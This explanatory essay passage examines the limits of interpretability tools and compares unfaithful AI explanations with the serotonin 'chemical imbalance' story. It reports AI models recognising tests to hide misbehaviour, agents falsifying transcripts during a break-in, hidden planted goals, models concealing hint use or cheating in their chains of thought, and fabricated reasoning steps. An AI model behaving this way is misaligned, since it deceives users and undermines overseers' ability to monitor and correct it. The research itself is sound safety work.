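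Researchers using sparse autoencoders found that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, which helps explain why they invent answers about familiar names. But Smith and colleagues were disappointed when they used the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent. A detector using one feature could not learn the training examples. A detector using about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's copy, *ĥ*, also did worse than probes trained on the original, *h*, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harm.

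The team did find one good use for the autoencoder's features, which showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned to detect the bracket instead of harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, reports similar results on such problems with simpler methods, so even this use may not need an autoencoder.

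Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot directly check whether an autoencoder has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using features that are mostly wrong.

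### Plausible labels for untrained networks

A language model can usually come up with a label for any set of passages, so a convincing label may mean little. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by labelling the features of networks that had learned nothing.

Researchers started with Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced the weights with random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and random networks and picked 100 features from each. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge where in new passages the feature was active. For the largest network, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions scored about as well on the random version as on the original. The gap between the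 two was wider for the smallest networks.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network passes on some of the structure in its input. A feature that is active whenever the word "tablet" appears is easy to describe, and a network can have one without any training. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

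Autoencoders sometimes find things that a model has learned, but a high score for the labels does not prove that they have. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a random network for comparison. A developer that says it has named millions of features should be able to say how many it would have named in a random network.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how features led to one output, which a list of the features active during the answer does not show. Anthropic says such a graph can "trace the chain of intermediate steps" from a particular prompt to the model's response.

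Researchers first run the model on a prompt. They then replace some of its hard-to-read parts with a substitute network made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder, and add a correction wherever the substitute's results differ from the original's. Next they calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one:

contribution of *s* to *t* = (strength of *s*) × (weight of the connection from *s* to *t*)

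They do the same for the connections to the output word, then remove the weak links and group features that seem to share a meaning. That leaves a diagram a person can follow. In the earlier example of the state containing Dallas, one path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

The diagram is still a hypothesis about the original model, since it describes the substitute. Researchers test it by changing a feature in the original model and seeing what happens. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the diagram's prediction could have turned out wrong.

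The researchers who built the method estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. Even a satisfying graph is incomplete, because its corrections stand for arithmetic that nobody has explained. The method also does not explain why the model drew on particular earlier words at each step, though this may be the most interesting part of an answer. Each graph explains the choice of only one word or piece of a word, so a hundred-word answer would need more than a hundred graphs.

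The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports scores from a small independent test of simplified graphs for two textbook questions about capitals. The method was already known to work well on these questions. On average, 53% of the influence of the question on the answer passed through the labelled features. The rest passed through parts that the simplified graphs left out or left unexplained. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 83%.

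If someone complained about the model's answer on the two medicines, the developer could try using this method to trace why the model said "yes". The developer might find a path through the concept of kidneys, or one that ran directly from a familiar drug name to a reassuring reply. Judging by the researchers' own estimate, the developer would more likely find nothing clear, and could not do this for everyone who asked.

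### Putting activity into words

The newest tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language rather than with a diagram. Some describe a single part of the network, and others describe everything active at one moment.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An agent looks at examples of what a neuron responds to, runs experiments and writes a short description. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "medicine" would distinguish most medical passages from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and used its description to predict the activity they had removed. Adding the predicted activity repaired 73% of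 the repairable damage, but this figure covers only cases where the neuron was strongly active.

Researchers can also describe a neuron by its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a tool called the J-lens to express a neuron's contribution in words. One neuron they examined adds "John" both when the model is asked about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is asked about the author of the fourth Gospel. An older automated description, based on what makes the neuron active, did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But facts were spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

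A natural language autoencoder describes a whole vector of activations. One language model, the verbaliser, reads the vector and writes a description. A second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. Developers would find this very convenient because the output is a sentence they could show to anyone.

The verbaliser's description is also the easiest output to trust too much. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbaliser can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report. A good match between the original and rebuilt vectors does not rule this out, because the second model may rebuild the vector from one true clue in the description without using an invented detail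 beside it. Suppose the verbaliser wrote that the chatbot was comparing how the kidneys remove two drugs. That description might have come from the activations, or it might have been a guess based on the subject of the question. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activity that supposedly concerned the kidneys and see whether the answer changed.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

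In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. Progress had disappointed the team. The errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of a network's internal activations showed no signs of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach". Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for it, but he told Wiblin in an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

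The team's new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, is to pick a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it works. Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction, *v*, that represented being tested. They then ran the tests again while subtracting some of that direction from the activations:

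*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

where *α* sets how much to subtract. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, after years of work by many researchers, did no better than this one subtraction.

The experiment shows that interpretability can correct a misleading test without explaining much about the model. But the 8% is less certain than it looks, because subtracting a direction may have side effects. Google DeepMind's researchers call this a central difficulty. When a model behaves worse after the intervention, it is hard to tell whether it no longer treats the situation as a test or whether the intervention has disturbed something else. A developer can rely on such a tool without fully understanding how it works, as psychiatrists do with lithium.

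The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, only work that beats them will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding. This objection matters less for users than for scientists. A tool that reliably detects a dangerous answer would protect the person with the two medicines even if it explained nothing. But its developer could not then cite the tool as evidence that the company understood the model.

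Google DeepMind's researchers also warned that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long chains of thought and agents in complicated settings. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a case. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all on a small scale. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report, and the investigators could not even query the main model involved. Henry concludes that the model went unread, which leaves open whether anyone could have read it. Given their limits, interpretability tools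 would probably not have explained much of what more than a thousand agents did over several days, although a probe might have raised an alarm earlier.

### Looking for hidden aims

Users might care less about how a model reached one answer than about whether it is secretly working towards something else. Researchers can test whether they would discover this by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with four teams in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Three teams succeeded, partly with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and could not see its weights or training data. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the result is as much evidence for the value of access as for the value of interpretability.

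Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing individual neurons before and after further training could help an auditor uncover hidden behaviour that the training had added to a model. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer that tested only such a model's outputs might sincerely tell users that the knowledge was gone.

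These experiments are encouraging, but the researchers knew there was something to find. An aim that arose by accident during training might be harder to recognise than one that somebody planted, and the auditors would have no answer to check against. What a clean result is worth depends on how often the audit would have caught a real problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden aim. Its audit catches half of such aims and raises a false alarm for 5% of models that have none. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim becomes

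(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%

So the audit has reduced the risk by a little under half. If it caught 95% of hidden aims, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.6%. A user who hears only that the company checked for hidden aims cannot tell these two audits apart. No developer can currently say with confidence which one its own audit resembles.

### The dispute over readable neurons

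On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that seemed to offer a much faster way to understand models. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons. He had helped produce some of that evidence.

One famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, though researchers had taken it as a sign of unrelated concepts packed together. He believes most neurons that seem to do several things started out doing one and expanded from there. In a language model, he followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

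He supported this with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, another open model. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders and the errors they introduce.

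Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and warned against taking the percentages too exactly, since they depend on how weak an activation counts and what qualifies as a single job. His essay also gives a figure of 99–100%, but only for the last layer of an improved image model. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone was less careful, declaring in the headline of *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible.

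Three other researchers were unimpressed, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK reported that he also thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Potts has also argued, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that it would be ill-considered to dismiss the field outright.

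Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or working with it. But some of the support comes from outside the company. Shone and Dunlap, working in a programme run by Anthropic, found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, which is consistent with Cammarata's audit.

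In work published in November, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying for each piece of text. The model's loss in predicting the next word rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on a small share of neurons at a time.

A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post does not test the claim that 90% have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

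### Labelled parts and explained behaviour

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things. Cammarata counted the parts that a person can label, while Hilton estimated how much of a model's inner workings anyone understands, including how the parts combine to produce its behaviour.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts and can do 10,000 things. Engineers have worked out what 900 of the parts respond to, and have explained from start to finish how the machine does one thing. They have labelled 90% of the parts and explained 0.01% of the behaviour. Labelling the remaining 100 parts would bring the first figure to 100% without changing the second.

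In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out what the second figure would require. Among other things, an explanation must be causal (it shows how parts of the network produce a result) and falsifiable (it makes predictions that could fail). For example, "The model said yes because it did not connect ibuprofen with the kidneys" explains a behaviour, and researchers could test it by strengthening that connection. "This neuron is active when the text mentions kidneys" only describes a part of the network.

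Labels alone would leave a developer far from such an explanation, as the numbers from Gemma 3 show. Even if researchers understood all but 3% of the neurons in its largest model, which nobody has shown, about 8,600 of the 286,000 neurons active on each word would still be unexplained. If they understood every neuron, they would still have to work out which ones mattered for a particular answer and how those neurons affected one another. Tigges and colleagues have begun to do this by tracing what drives each neuron and what its output affects, but mostly for one neuron at a time.

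Nobody has an agreed way to count a model's inner workings, so Hilton's figure of 0.01% is better read as "almost none" than as a measurement. Understanding of the parts could also improve for years before it proves useful. Biologists had names for most of the organs long before they could explain what many of them did, and the names helped. Cammarata concedes that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter. His audit gives good reason to expect faster progress than many researchers expected a year ago, but it does not justify a developer in claiming to understand 90% of its model.

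### What a developer could tell users

Developers can already make some honest claims about looking inside a model if they are specific, but other claims that sound almost the same have little evidence to support them. The table applies to commercial models as of the end of 2026.

| What a developer might say | Does the evidence support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We can detect some known concepts in the model's activity." | Yes, if it names the concepts and gives the error rates | Probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly in one careful test, but a probe finds only what its makers looked for. |
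| "We can see why it answered this." | Rarely | Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried. The claim is fair only if the developer has traced this answer and confirmed the result by changing the model's activity. |
| "We can read the model's thoughts in plain English." | No | A tool that writes descriptions can invent them. They are useful as ideas to test. |
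| "We checked for hidden aims." | Only as a report of what it did | Auditors have found aims that colleagues planted. The developer should say which methods it used and how often they find planted aims. |
| "The model has no hidden aims." | No | No audit is known to catch them all. |
| "We looked for signs that the model recognised our tests." | Yes, if it also reports what it found | Subtracting one direction revealed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary tests had missed, though possible side effects make the exact rate uncertain. |
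| "We removed the model's dangerous knowledge." | Usually not | Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge. |
| "We understand most of the model." | No | Researchers may be able to label most neurons in some models, but they have explained very little of what those models do. |

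## Whether a plausible explanation is better than none

Developers can rarely trace why a model gave a particular answer, but the model will almost always give a reason when asked. The reason usually sounds right, and the person asking may prefer it to hearing that nobody knows. Doctors who prescribed antidepressants had a similar choice. They did not know how the drugs relieved depression, and they could admit this or tell patients a simple story about a chemical imbalance in the brain.

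### The chemical imbalance story

The idea that low serotonin causes depression grew out of the drugs used to treat it. In the late 1950s the psychiatrist Roland Kuhn gave a new drug to ten patients in a Swiss hospital who had been severely depressed for years. Their mood lifted within three weeks, and nobody knew why. In the 1960s researchers found that people with Parkinson's disease lack dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. NPR's *When It Comes To Depression, Serotonin Isn't The Whole Story* (2012) describes how this made it easy to suppose that depressed people lacked some chemical too. Researchers argued for decades about which one. The popularity of Prozac, which acts selectively on serotonin, then made low serotonin the favoured explanation.

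Drug companies were careful on their labels. GlaxoSmithKline wrote that the benefit of paroxetine, sold as Paxil, "is presumed to be linked to potentiation of serotonergic activity", meaning it assumed the drug helped by strengthening serotonin's effects. The label did not mention a deficiency, but the company's advertising told the public that Paxil "can help restore the balance of serotonin". Lacasse and Leo pointed out in *Serotonin and Depression* (2005) that scientists have never established what the correct balance would be.

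Other companies did much the same. *Depression Isn't Caused By Low Serotonin. So How Do Antidepressants Work?* (Science Friday, 2022) describes a 2001 television commercial for Zoloft in which the narrator admitted that the cause of depression was unknown but promised that the drug "works to correct this imbalance". *Questionable Advertising of Psychotropic Medications and Disease Mongering* (Lacasse and Leo, 2006) reports an even wider gap between label and advertising for Abilify, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The label gave the mechanism as unknown, while advertisements claimed that the drug worked "like a thermostat to restore balance".

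Under American rules, a drug advertisement is misleading if it makes claims about how the drug works that experts do not regard as established, unless it discloses this and the limits of the evidence. Lacasse and Leo could not find a single advertisement for this group of antidepressants that did so, and as far as they know the FDA never sent a company a warning letter about it. When Lacasse complained, an FDA reviewer replied that such statements were meant for the part of the public that "functions at no higher than a 6th grade reading level". That is a poor defence, because "we don't know how this drug works" is easier to read than a claim about serotonin.

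### What doctors told patients

Some doctors told patients the theory without believing it. In a 2010 radio interview, the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat said he often told patients they presumably had some sort of deficiency, "not because I really believe it" but because patients want to know something. He thought they would not want to hear that a psychiatrist has essentially no idea how the drugs work. In 2015, Lacasse and Leo also reported that Wayne Goodman, who chaired an FDA committee on psychiatric drugs, called the theory "a useful metaphor" but could not bring himself to use it with his own patients.

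Nobody knows how many doctors did what Carlat did. Ronald Pies, a psychiatrist and former editor of the trade journal Psychiatric Times, called the chemical imbalance theory "a kind of urban legend" that well-informed psychiatrists never seriously put forward. In *What We Tell Patients about Depression* (Psychiatric Times, 2021), he asked whether anyone had checked patients' memories against their psychiatrists' notes. The question is fair because patients may misremember, but their faulty memories cannot explain Carlat's admission.

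Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, surveyed more than 1,200 American students who had heard the chemical imbalance story. Students most often mentioned hearing it in class or from the internet and other media. But once the researchers controlled for symptoms, diagnosis and treatment, only hearing it from a doctor, therapist or other health professional predicted stronger belief. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that people give special weight to an explanation from whoever is treating them. They may also give extra weight to a chatbot's explanation, because they have chosen to ask it.

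### The evidence about serotonin

*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) is an umbrella review, or a review of earlier reviews, that included 17 studies across six lines of research. Depressed people did not have less of serotonin's main breakdown product in their spinal fluid. A genetic study of up to 115,257 people found no link between depression and a gene that affects how the brain handles serotonin. Researchers can lower serotonin with a drink that lacks tryptophan, which the body needs to make it. This did not depress most healthy volunteers, though there was weak evidence of an effect in 75 people with a family history of depression. Moncrieff and colleagues found no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression, but acknowledged that most of the reviews they relied on were of low quality.

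Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues replied in *A leaky umbrella has little value* (2023), accusing them of selective reporting and of using home-made criteria to grade the evidence. In their best example, people who had recovered from depression and were not taking antidepressants took the tryptophan-free drink, and their mood fell sharply. They also cite studies in which depressed people had less tryptophan in their blood, and a small brain-imaging study in which depressed people released less serotonin. They conclude that serotonin plays a role in people who have depression or are vulnerable to it.

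The critics have a good case that Moncrieff and colleagues dismissed serotonin too completely. But they were defending the claim that the serotonin system is somehow disturbed in some vulnerable people, which is very different from the advertisements' story of a shortage that a pill makes up. Nobody on either side of the dispute produced evidence that doctors could find such a shortage in a patient and correct it.

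### A drug that works and a story that does not

The Conversation's *The chemical imbalance theory of depression is dead* points out that the theory's failure has no bearing on whether antidepressants work, because the theory came from the drugs and not the other way round. Lacasse and Leo noted that a drug's effectiveness doesn't prove such a theory either, since aspirin cures headaches and nobody concludes that headaches come from a lack of aspirin.

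The trials show that antidepressants have a modest benefit over placebo. *Placebo effect in the treatment with antidepressants* reports a leading estimate of 0.30 standard deviations. In a randomly chosen pair of patients, one on the drug and one on placebo, the patient on the drug would have improved more about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing. Researchers disagree about whether such a small average difference matters to patients.

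Horowitz and Moncrieff write in *Chemical Imbalance Theory of Depression* that leading psychiatrists responded to the 2022 review mainly by saying that antidepressants work and it does not matter how. That may be a good reason to keep prescribing them, but it leaves open whether patients gave informed consent. A patient who heard that a pill would correct a deficiency knew what she was taking, and perhaps its side effects, but had a false belief about why she needed it.

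The false belief could affect her decision. In a 2014 experiment that Lacasse and Leo describe, researchers told one group of depressed students that they had a confirmed serotonin imbalance. Compared with a control group, these students found medication more credible than psychotherapy and expected it to work better. They were also more pessimistic about recovering and felt less able to control their moods. Schroder and colleagues note that drugs and psychotherapy are about equally effective for most cases of depression, so the story was material by the standard in Canterbury's case because it could lead patients to reject an equally good treatment.

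Some people defended the story even though they knew it was wrong. The pharmacologist Alan Frazer told NPR that it made patients more comfortable about taking a drug and more open about their illness. The psychiatrist Pedro Delgado added that uncertainty is itself stressful and that people feel better when they think they understand. Both benefits are plausible, but the students in the experiment did not blame themselves any less after hearing the story. Doctors could also have reassured patients by telling them something true, for example that depression is common and that several treatments help.

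The drug's effectiveness therefore did not make the story true, and telling the story could still undermine consent, even with good intentions. Developers could make a similar mistake by assuming that a chatbot's explanation must be sound because its answer was right.

### Explanations from a second program

One way to explain an opaque model is to build a simpler one that imitates it. Suppose *f* is a neural network that scores loan applications, and *g* is a short formula that people can read. Software changes the details of an application slightly many times, records the network's score for each version, and chooses the *g* that minimises

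sum of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over all the versions *x*

The bank then presents *g* as the explanation for what *f* did. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), by Babic, Gerke, Cohen and colleagues, argues that this is a mistake. The network made the decision, and the formula only imitates the network. A formula that imitated it perfectly would be the network, so there must be cases in which they disagree. Babic and colleagues call what people gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", because they come away thinking they understand the network when they understand something else.

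For example, the bank's network might refuse people from certain postcodes, where most residents have low incomes. A formula based on income could then match the network's decision in 95 cases out of 100. If the woman who wanted a van was told that her income was too low, she might spend a year raising it, reapply from the same address and be refused again. The formula would also hide what may be unlawful discrimination. Babic and colleagues similarly warn that these explanations can obstruct an investigation into a mistake.

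They add that a tiny change to the input, such as to a few pixels of a scan, may produce a very different explanation, which should worry a doctor who relies on it. Like London, they would rather see clinical trials of how a system performs when its users work with it. For decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would instead use a readable model from the start, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

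Their argument does not make every approximation useless. Physicists trust the approximations they use because these predict what will happen in new cases. The bank could test the formula the same way, by changing the woman's income in the application and running the network again. If the refusal stands, the explanation is wrong. If the network approves her, the bank can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have changed the decision, but it still can't tell her how the network weighed everything else.

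### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model can produce an explanation without a second program by describing its own reasoning in fluent English. The clearest comparison between such a description and the model's internal computation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. The model described carrying the one, but it had combined an estimate of the sum with a last digit from something like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5.

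Anthropic suggested that the model's explanations differ from how it does arithmetic because it learned to explain from text that people had written, but had to develop its own method for the calculations. Training did little to connect the two.

Whether the false account matters depends on who is asking. A child learning to add would lose nothing, because carrying the one is a correct method. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with much longer numbers could be misled, because carrying works for numbers of any length and the model's own method might not.

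Anthropic's researchers also gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, and suggested that the answer was 4. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model worked backwards from 4 to find that an intermediate value had to be 0.8, then wrote down 0.8 as though it had calculated it. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that in other cases the model wrote that it had run a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, however, which it could do, the steps it wrote matched those the researchers found inside it.

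### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers can test a chain of thought without looking inside the network. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

cases where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

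In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. The rest of the time, the models gave other reasons for their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint but denied seeing it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, individual models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and training method affected this rate more than model size did.

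The rate was poor, at 53.9%, for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody. People often give chatbots such hints. If the person with the two medicines had written "I'm fairly sure these are fine together", the chatbot might have agreed because of that remark, then explained that the medicines act on different systems of the body.

Young also counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. He takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. But the final answers may show fewer signs of the hint because they are shorter and leave more out. Either way, users who see only the final answer miss information that was often present in the thinking.

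These percentages vary with how they are measured. Young used three methods to judge whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint in the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Different tests of DeepSeek-R1 have given figures of 39% and 59%. Every explanation leaves something out, so omitting a hint is not quite the same as lying about it, but someone relying on an answer would want to know if a hint had changed it.

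### How far to trust a chain of thought

Barez and colleagues list the conditions a chain of thought must meet to explain an answer. Replacing any step with its opposite must affect the result. The answer must actually depend on the steps, and the chain must include every important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they allow that a model could reason badly and still describe that reasoning faithfully.

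Models break these conditions in ways a reader can miss. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct figure of 13 cm in the next line without noting the change. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

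Barez and colleagues suspect that the problem is partly due to how the models are built. A network does many things at once, but a chain of thought describes them one at a time, so the text can follow only one of several paths to the answer. They admit that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

The best argument on the other side is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing things down. The written steps are then part of the calculation, as in long division on paper. This makes chains of thought valuable for catching misconduct, because a model planning something complicated may have to write out the plan. Barez and colleagues accept this and want developers to keep using chains of thought for monitoring.

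A company monitoring a million conversations benefits if even some bad intentions appear in the text, but a user with one answer needs to know whether the reasons given are the ones that led to it. A model can also often answer a question about two common medicines without working anything out, so the steps it writes may have had very little effect on the answer.

Training can make matters worse, because graders see only the text of an explanation and so reward the ones that convince them. In an OpenAI experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed that it was cheating. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on cheating. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, which is another reason to be cautious about trusting a model's stated reasoning.

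Many researchers still treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7% relied on the reasoning being a true account. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 (40%) did, even though false explanations can be especially harmful in medicine.

### Whether models can report their internal states

Some experiments suggest that models have a limited ability to report what is happening inside them. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a direction in a model's activations that represented a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model was doing something else. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept only about 20% of the time, but it almost never reported one when he had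 added nothing. A model that only invented plausible answers could not have done this, because nothing in the conversation revealed the concept.

Another group, led by Dillon Plunkett, trained models to choose between things such as flats or loans using randomly assigned weights for features like price and size. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature counted, the models' answers matched the weights moderately well. Training the models to report the weights made their answers more accurate, even about other choices.

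These results are encouraging because developers might one day train models to describe themselves accurately. For now, developers can check such reports only when they already know the truth because they planted the concept or set the weights. They did neither for the chatbot's answer about two medicines, so nobody can tell whether its account of that answer is accurate.

People also misreport their own reasons. Barez and colleagues think it is still fair to hold models to a higher standard, partly because developers can look inside a model, which nobody may do to a person without consent. Kahn adds that people can at least guess what mistakes others will make, because human minds work in broadly similar ways, whereas a model may fail in ways that no person would.

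### When simplifying becomes deceiving

A defender of plausible explanations can say that all explanations simplify. The London Underground map gets distances badly wrong, but this helps passengers, who use it to choose trains. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not describe every calculation to be faithful, as long as it gets the important causes right.

The map would mislead someone who used it to decide whether to walk. A simplification therefore has to be judged by how people will use it. It becomes deception when the speaker lets the listener take it as fact while knowing, or having good reason to suspect, that it is false or unproven in a way that matters to the listener's decision.

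In a leaflet, the American Psychiatric Association told the public that doctors may prescribe antidepressants "to correct imbalances in the levels of chemicals in the brain" (quoted in Moncrieff 2014, *The Chemical Imbalance Theory of Depression*). Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists began the explanation in its own leaflet with "we don't know for certain, but we think". The British leaflet was just as simple and named the same two chemicals, but readers could tell that the explanation was a theory.

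On this test, a doctor who sincerely believed the serotonin story was mistaken, while Carlat was deceiving his patients, even if he meant it kindly. Intention matters less for a company, because it can choose not to find out whether its explanations are true. A developer that has read the research on chains of thought has good reason to doubt its chatbot's explanations, whether or not anyone at the company wants to mislead users.

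Placebo researchers sometimes have to mislead volunteers. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* recommends telling volunteers beforehand that some descriptions will be inaccurate, so that they can decide whether to take part on those terms. A developer could similarly tell users that a chatbot's account of its reasoning may be invented. But volunteers accept being misled because the study could not work otherwise, whereas a chatbot can answer a question about medicines without claiming to know how it reached the answer.

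### "It only predicts the next word"

Developers, journalists and teachers often say that a language model only predicts the next word. This accurately describes the first stage of training, and the model does produce its text piece by piece. But "only" is misleading, because later training rewards whole answers. Kahn also reports that when Claude writes a poem, it picks a rhyming word in advance and then builds the line towards it, so predicting the next word can involve planning several words ahead.

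Nearly half of Americans in the Searchlight Institute's survey thought a chatbot looks up answers in a database. For them, the sentence is a useful simplification. It replaces a belief that makes them trust the chatbot too much with one that makes them more careful, and the missing details would not change what they should do.

The same sentence would be deceptive if a developer used it to reassure people that a model could not plan or mislead. Researchers have found planning inside models, and developers test for deceit because they think it is possible. A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI agents would be relying on the part of the sentence that is wrong. The developer can avoid the problem by dropping "only" and saying that the model first learned by predicting the next word.

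### "Here is how I reached my answer"

This sentence is harder to defend because it is worded as a report of what happened. If the chatbot tells the person with the two medicines that it compared how the body handles each drug, the person will probably believe it and may trust the answer more as a result. The developer usually has no evidence that the chatbot made that comparison.

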